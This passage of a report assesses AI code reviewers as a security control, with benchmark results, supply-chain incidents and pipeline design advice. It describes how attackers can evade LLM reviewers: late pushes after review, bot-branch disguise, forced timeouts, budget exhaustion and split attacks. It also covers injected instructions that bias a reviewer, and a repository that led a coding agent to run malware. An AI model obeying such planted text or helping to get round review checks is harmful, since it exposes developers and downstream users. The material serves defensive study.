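The exploit prompt raised Sonnet 5's accuracy from 62.9% to 74.7% but barely changed its d′. By this measure, Sonnet 5 flagged code less readily but got no better at recognising vulnerabilities. Opus 5, Anthropic's stronger model, raised alarms less readily than Sonnet 5 and was also better at recognising vulnerabilities, with a higher d′ under both prompts.

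AWS's false-positive rates are much higher than teams should expect on ordinary changes, because AWS discarded samples that leading models easily got right. That selection may also have lowered the scores of the models used to make it. Datadog's 87% detection rate and 0.03% false-positive rate would give a d′ of about 4.6, which is high partly because most harmless pull requests look nothing like attacks.

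AWS considers false-positive and miss rates below 10% the minimum for production use, and no model achieved both with either prompt. That standard is too lenient for a team looking only for malicious code, because a false-positive rate just under 10% would be about as bad as that of the early BewAIre prototypes, which Datadog considered unsustainable.

### Backdoors in compiled programs

BinaryAudit, a benchmark from the software company Quesma, uses code that people deliberately made malicious. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team put backdoors into open-source network programs and compiled them into machine code. One backdoor runs any command an attacker sends in an undocumented web header. AI agents received the compiled program and tools for analysing it, but no source code. In most tasks they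 had to locate the backdoor, and in a few they only had to pick out the altered programs from a group of three.

This is harder than reviewing a pull request, where the reviewer can read the source code and see what changed. The detection rates are therefore weak evidence about pull-request review, but the test shows how differently models behave under uncertainty.

The current ranking in Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* covers 26 models, none newer than March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro share the highest detection rate, 49%.

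The ranking page lists false-positive rates for only two models. The other rates below are averages over eight clean programs, calculated from Quesma's separate results for Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.2 Codex and GPT-5.4 at default and extra-high effort. The same calculation reproduces the published rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 Codex at extra-high effort.

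| Model | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex, extra-high effort | 46% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44% | 62% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, extra-high effort | 42% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high effort | 18% | 29% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 9% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2% | 4% |

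Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Codex at extra-high effort found nearly the same share of backdoors, but Gemini raised false alarms in most of its runs on clean programs and GPT-5.2 Codex raised none. In one clean server, Gemini 3 Pro reported that an attacker could run commands through a setting for cache times, but the source code treats the setting as a number and never executes it. Gemini 3.1 Pro found only slightly more backdoors than Gemini 3 Pro but raised far fewer false alarms.

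GPT-5.4 at default effort also raised few false alarms, but only because it rarely reported anything. On Quesma's *dnsmasq backdoor detect negative*, a test with a clean network server, 15 of the 26 models, including GPT-5.4, passed every run, so passing a clean test doesn't show that a model can detect malicious code. More effort raised GPT-5.2 Codex's detection rate from 9% to 46% with no false alarms.

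Opus 4.6 made the opposite mistake from Gemini 3 Pro on a backdoored version of the same server. It found the code that ran commands from a network packet, but treated this as the server's normal way of running scripts and never checked where the commands came from.

Price did not reliably predict performance. Among Anthropic's models from late 2025, detection rose with tier, from 11% for Haiku 4.5 to 26% for Sonnet 4.5 and 37% for Opus 4.5. But Google's Gemini 3 Flash matched Opus 4.5 on both measures, and its runs cost $25 in total, compared with $205 for Opus 4.5.

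The false-positive rates are rough, because each model had only about 24 runs on clean programs. Even GPT-5.2 Codex, which had no false positives, could have a true false-positive rate of about 12%. Some failures may also have been timeouts. For example, GPT-5.4 at extra-high effort sometimes failed simple tool-use exercises, on which its runs averaged around 50 minutes.

Grabowski and colleagues say practical malware detection needs a false-positive rate below 0.001%, because nearly all software is safe. If one program in 100,000 were malicious, a detector with a 0.001% rate would raise about one false alarm for each malicious program it caught, even if it caught them all. To show with 95% confidence that a detector meets this standard, testers would need to run it on about 300,000 clean programs with no false alarms.

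## When does automated review work as a security control?

Automated review protects a project only from harmful code that has to pass through it, and only if a detection keeps the code out. A reviewer can therefore have a high detection rate but give little protection. As a rough formula:

Share of attacks stopped = c × d × a

Here c is the share of attacks that reach the reviewer, d is its detection rate, and a is the share of detections that stop the code. Suppose half of all attacks arrive as pull requests, the reviewer catches 79% of those (the best result on PRWeaver's planted flaws), and 90% of detections prevent a merge. The project then stops 0.5 × 0.79 × 0.9 ≈ 36% of attacks, and perfect detection would raise this only to 45%. Nobody seems to have measured c, but two well-documented compromises show how attackers can bypass review.

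### Attacks that skip the pull request

The first compromise was of tj-actions/changed-files, which lists the files that a change touches. It is a GitHub Action, a ready-made step that projects add to their automated builds, and more than 23,000 repositories used it. In March 2025 attackers altered it to print access keys and other secrets into the build logs, which anyone can read if the repository is public.

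Unit 42's *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* (2025) reconstructs the attack, which relied on version tags. A tag is a label such as "v1" that points to a version of the code, and anyone with write access can usually point it at different code.

1. On 11 March, the attackers moved the "v1" tag of another Action, reviewdog/action-setup, to malicious code for 110 minutes.
2. The tj-actions project used that Action indirectly in its own builds. One of these builds ran the malicious code and leaked a token that allowed the attackers to write to the tj-actions repository.
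3. On 14 March, they used this access against an open-source project belonging to the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which says the attack did no damage.
4. Less than two hours later, they pointed the tags of tj-actions/changed-files at malicious code. Esler (2025), in *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised*, counts 361 tags.

Accounts differ on how the malicious commit got into the repository. Unit 42 says the attackers disguised it as the work of Renovate, a bot that updates dependencies, and added it to a genuine Renovate pull request that the project merged automatically. Sharma (2025), in *Harden-Runner detection*, says the attackers created it outside the repository. If Unit 42 is right, a reviewer could have read the code before the merge.

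But the attackers didn't need a pull request. In the reviewdog attack, they put their code in a fork, a personal copy of the repository, and moved the tag to that code. Projects that used either Action had even less chance to review the change, because their own files still referred to the same tag and showed no diff.

A model could probably have recognised the code as malicious. Lamb and colleagues report that BewAIre classified a commit from the campaign as malicious, and that commit has the same identifier as the one Unit 42 discusses in the reviewdog attack. But a network monitor from Sharma's company, StepSecurity, exposed the tj-actions compromise when it detected builds contacting an unexpected address.

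The second compromise involved litellm, a Python package that gives programs access to many language models. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind litellm, blame Trivy, a security scanner that their build system used without pinning it to a specific version. They believe a compromised copy of Trivy read litellm's publishing passwords, which the build system kept where the scanner could reach them.

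On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of litellm directly to PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the project's GitHub repository was unaffected. Reviewing litellm's pull requests could not have caught the attack, because none of them contained the malicious code.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI quarantined the package. LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for only about 40 minutes. PyPI's longer window is more plausible, since that many downloads in 40 minutes would be about 3,000 a minute, well above the package's usual 1,500 to 2,000.

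| How harmful code arrives | Example | What a pull-request reviewer receives |
|---|---|---|
| A contributor's pull request | hackerbot-claw's attack on Datadog | The code |
| A commit added to a bot's pull request | tj-actions, in Unit 42's account | The code, if the merge waits for review |
| A moved version tag | reviewdog and tj-actions | Nothing |
| A package uploaded straight to a registry | litellm | Nothing |
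| An update to a locked dependency | A project updating litellm | Usually a version number and checksum |

Other controls have to cover the routes that bypass review. Projects can refer to a GitHub Action by its exact commit identifier, which an attacker can't redirect, and use lock files to fix the versions of their packages. PyPI also recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes an installer ignore releases less than, say, three days old. A cooldown of that length would have protected users from the malicious litellm versions, but it depends on scanners or less cautious users finding the malware first.

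### Whether a finding blocks the merge

Neither Anthropic's Claude Code Review nor Copilot code review blocks a merge by default, even if the pull request contains harmful code. A team using Anthropic's reviewer can build its own merge check from the machine-readable counts of important findings, minor findings and "pre-existing" bugs, which are bugs the pull request did not introduce. If the check blocks only on important findings, an attack split across several pull requests could still get through, because the reviewer might label the part already merged as pre-existing.

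To keep false alarms from holding up work, a team could start by letting the LLM reviewer only comment on changes, and measure how often its comments are right. The team could then let it block changes only for the most reliable kinds of finding, such as code that sends credentials to an outside address.

If a repository requires one approval and lets Copilot supply it, a flaw that Copilot misses can reach the main branch without anyone having read the code. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* says approval is still a human decision.

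### When the review runs

A review that finishes before the merge can keep malicious code out of the main branch, while one that runs afterwards, like Datadog's, can only limit the damage. Even a short exposure can be serious, as with the reviewdog tag, which pointed to malicious code for less than two hours. The wait for a review is usually short. Copilot typically takes under 30 seconds, according to GitHub, and Anthropic's slower reviewer usually finishes within an hour.

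The reviewer also has to read the final version of the change. Administrators can set Anthropic's reviewer to run only once, and GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2025) describes reviewing each push as a separate option. With a single review, an attacker can open a harmless pull request, wait for the review and then add the malicious code. According to Unit 42, the tj-actions attackers added their commit to a pull request that was already open. A new commit cancels Copilot's approval, which gives some protection against this.

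A review before the merge can still come too late if the build system runs the proposed code with access to secrets. Attackers have also injected commands through pull-request titles that a build script used carelessly. PyPI therefore advises maintainers to avoid pull_request_target, a GitHub trigger that is hard to use securely.

### When a review fails or skips code

A review can time out, crash or run out of budget, so the team has to decide whether a change may proceed without a completed review. Anthropic describes Claude Code Review as "best-effort", meaning that a failed review doesn't block the merge or restart by itself. If an organisation reaches its monthly spending limit, the tool skips the review and posts a comment to report this. Reviews resume in the next billing period or when an administrator raises the limit.

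This is sensible for a tool that helps developers find bugs, but it gives an attacker a reason to make reviews fail. A very large change might cause a timeout, and a flood of pull requests might use up the budget. A security control should therefore require a completed review of the latest commit. Checking only that there are no serious findings is not enough, since a failed review has none. If 1% of reviews failed at a company with 10,000 pull requests a week, people would have to rerun or replace about 100 reviews each week.

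Automated reviewers can also leave parts of a change unread. BewAIre stops splitting a huge diff after a certain number of pieces to avoid running indefinitely, and Lamb and colleagues don't say what happens to the rest. Besides dependency files, Copilot is designed to skip logs and SVG images, according to *GitHub Copilot code review*, a page by its competitor Qodo.

Anthropic suggests that teams consider excluding generated code, lock files and bot-written branches from review, since they lead to many useless comments. In the tj-actions attack, the malicious commit was titled "lock file maintenance" and disguised as a bot's work. A rule that skipped the bot's branches would have skipped this commit too. A safer rule would exclude a bot's change only if it is limited to files the bot normally updates and another tool checks those files.

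### Who may override a finding

People need a way to override false alarms, but whoever wrote a change shouldn't be able to do so alone. GitHub describes blocking a merge until developers have fixed the serious findings or dismissed them with a reason. In its example, the developer dismisses a finding as intentional, with a reason such as "Used in tests". That reason may be true and the code harmless, but attackers can also put malicious code in test files.

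A second person, preferably someone who knows the code and did not write the change, could confirm dismissals of serious findings. This also helps if an attacker steals an account, because they would need to deceive or compromise someone else too. The system should record who dismissed each finding and why, so that investigators can look for other questionable dismissals after an attack.

### Checking what the author says

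Chen and colleagues treat a change's description and comments as unverified. A team should distrust the author's name just as much, because Git lets people enter any name they like. In the tj-actions attack, a commit without a verified signature falsely named Renovate as its author. BewAIre listed a missing signature and a misleading message among its reasons for calling the related commit malicious.

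A valid signature only shows that someone had access to a particular key or account, so the reviewer should judge a trusted maintainer's code by the same standard as a stranger's. Otherwise, an attacker using a maintainer's stolen account would get a more lenient review.

The reviewer's instructions need similar protection. Anthropic's reviewer gives the highest priority to instructions in a file called REVIEW.md, and Copilot takes custom instructions from the branch under review. A team can require a person to approve any change to these instructions. Loading them from the main branch would be safer still, because an author then couldn't change the rules for their own review.

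### Confining the reviewer

The litellm attack shows why a security tool should have as little access as possible. Trivy, a vulnerability scanner, ran with access to the project's publishing credentials, so whoever controlled Trivy could take them. An LLM reviewer creates a similar risk even if nobody tampers with it, because the text it reviews may contain an attacker's instructions to the model.

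The danger is greatest if the model can run commands. According to eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026), Mozilla's 0DIN team showed that a harmless-looking repository could lead Claude Code to download and run a malicious program that gave the attacker remote access to the developer's machine. The agent was setting up a project, which requires more freedom than reviewing one.

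PRGuard works from a sealed copy of the repository. It doesn't run the project's code, and nothing in the pull request can make it fetch material from the internet. The model can request only certain kinds of related code, and the text under review can't change the order of the steps. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that hidden instructions could still bias the model's judgement or use up its limited requests for evidence. These limits can therefore prevent a manipulated reviewer from stealing secrets, but not from approving bad code.

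A read-only reviewer, however, can't test a suspected flaw by running the program. A team that wants such tests can run them on a disposable machine with no secrets and no network access. Teams should also check what access a commercial reviewer has. Anthropic's reviewer needs read access to the repository and write access to comments and check results, but its installation also requests broader permissions that other Claude features use.

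### A backdoor in a job offer

*A backdoor in a LinkedIn job offer* (Imankulov, 2026) shows, through one developer's experience, how a confined reviewer can help. Someone posing as a recruiter for a cryptocurrency startup asked Imankulov to look at a problem with outdated packages in a public repository. He was suspicious, so he copied the code to a temporary server and asked a coding agent to flag anything suspicious, giving it only the tools for listing, searching and reading files.

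The agent almost immediately pointed to a file of about 250 lines that looked like tests. The file assembled a web address from fragments, then ran whatever code the server sent back. Installing the project's packages would have run the file automatically, and the supposed recruiter kept urging Imankulov to install them. The repository's 39 commits carried the name of a real developer, who told Imankulov that he had never worked on the project.

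Imankulov had missed the backdoor in the same file himself. He told The Register that he had skimmed the file and taken it for sloppy code (*Python dev saved from disaster by intuition and AI*).

This is one success, and developers are more likely to write about an agent that finds a backdoor than one that misses it. The code was also openly malicious, which models usually recognise. But the review worked as a control because it happened before the code could run, the agent had nothing to steal and no way to execute the code, and Imankulov acted on the warning. His suspicion was just as important, since no company system would have reviewed a repository he downloaded for a job interview.

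### What happens after the first detection

If an attacker can keep trying, and each attempt has the same independent chance of detection d, the probability that at least one of n attempts gets through is:

P = 1 − dⁿ

For three attempts at 79%, this gives 1 − 0.79³ ≈ 51%, or about an even chance.

| Detection rate | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 21% | 51% | 91% |
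| 95% | 5% | 14% | 40% |
| 99% | 1% | 3% | 10% |

If the project instead shuts out the attacker after the first detection, the attacker's probability of success stays at 21% however many attempts they had planned, because the first one has to succeed. An attacker who can return under new accounts gets one attempt per account, so n in the formula becomes the number of accounts. A stolen maintainer's account is much harder to replace than a newly created one.

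Real attempts are not independent. The table is too pessimistic if resubmitting the same flaw produces the same detection each time, as it may. But an attacker can also learn from each review, and then the table is too optimistic. Ordinary code review makes this learning easy because the reviewer explains the problem. If a review runs after every push, the attacker can keep revising the flaw until the reviewer no longer flags it.

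The right response to flagged code depends on what the code does. If it steals credentials, the project should immediately suspend the author's account and revoke its access tokens. A missing permission check is usually an honest mistake, and banning everyone who makes one would drive away good contributors. A person could instead examine the author's other recent changes and watch for a second serious flaw. They should also check changes already merged, because at a 79% detection rate, about one in five persistent attackers will have got something through before the first detection.

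### Testing a team's own reviewer

Published detection rates may not apply to a particular team's code, prompt or settings, so the team should run its own test. Its past vulnerabilities are a good starting point, as in Airbnb's test. The security newsletter tl;dr sec describes a company that tests with 66 of its own past vulnerabilities, 46 from the bug-reporting platform HackerOne and 20 from incidents and audits. People and conventional scanners had missed all of them. The company's two AI reviewers, Claude Code and Codex, together caught 50 (75.8%).

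The 95% confidence interval for that result runs from about 64% to 84%. The true rate for new flaws could be lower still, because the company updates its review rules when it finds new bugs, and some of the 66 may have influenced those rules. A team can avoid this problem by setting aside some cases and never using them to adjust the prompt.

Past vulnerabilities are mostly accidents, so the team also needs to plant flaws in a copy of its repository. Useful cases include a page that lacks a permission check, a build script that sends credentials to an outside address, and an attack split across two pull requests. The team can validate each planted flaw with a working exploit, as Wang and colleagues did. Every flaw should have a harmless counterpart, and the test should also include a sample of everyday changes to measure false alarms.

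These cases should go through the whole review system, with the same triggers, exclusions and merge rules as real changes. The team can try to evade the controls as well as the model, for example by adding malicious code after the first review, hiding it in a bot's pull request or making the change so large that the review times out. For each case, the team should record whether the system stopped the merge and whether the review identified the right flaw. The test copy should contain no working credentials and have no way to release software.

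The team should repeat the test whenever the model, prompt or harness changes, using the same cases for the old and new versions. Suppose a new model catches six flaws that the old one missed, but misses two that the old one caught. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 29% of the time, so this result is only weak evidence of improvement. Running each version several times would show how much of the difference is random, and adding more cases would give a clearer answer.

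Running such a test on 60 cases would cost $36 at the $0.60 per scan that Yang and colleagues reported for GPT-6 sol, or $900 to $1,500 at the average price of Anthropic's hosted reviewer. Copilot customers should repeat the test regularly, because GitHub can change the model without any action on their part.
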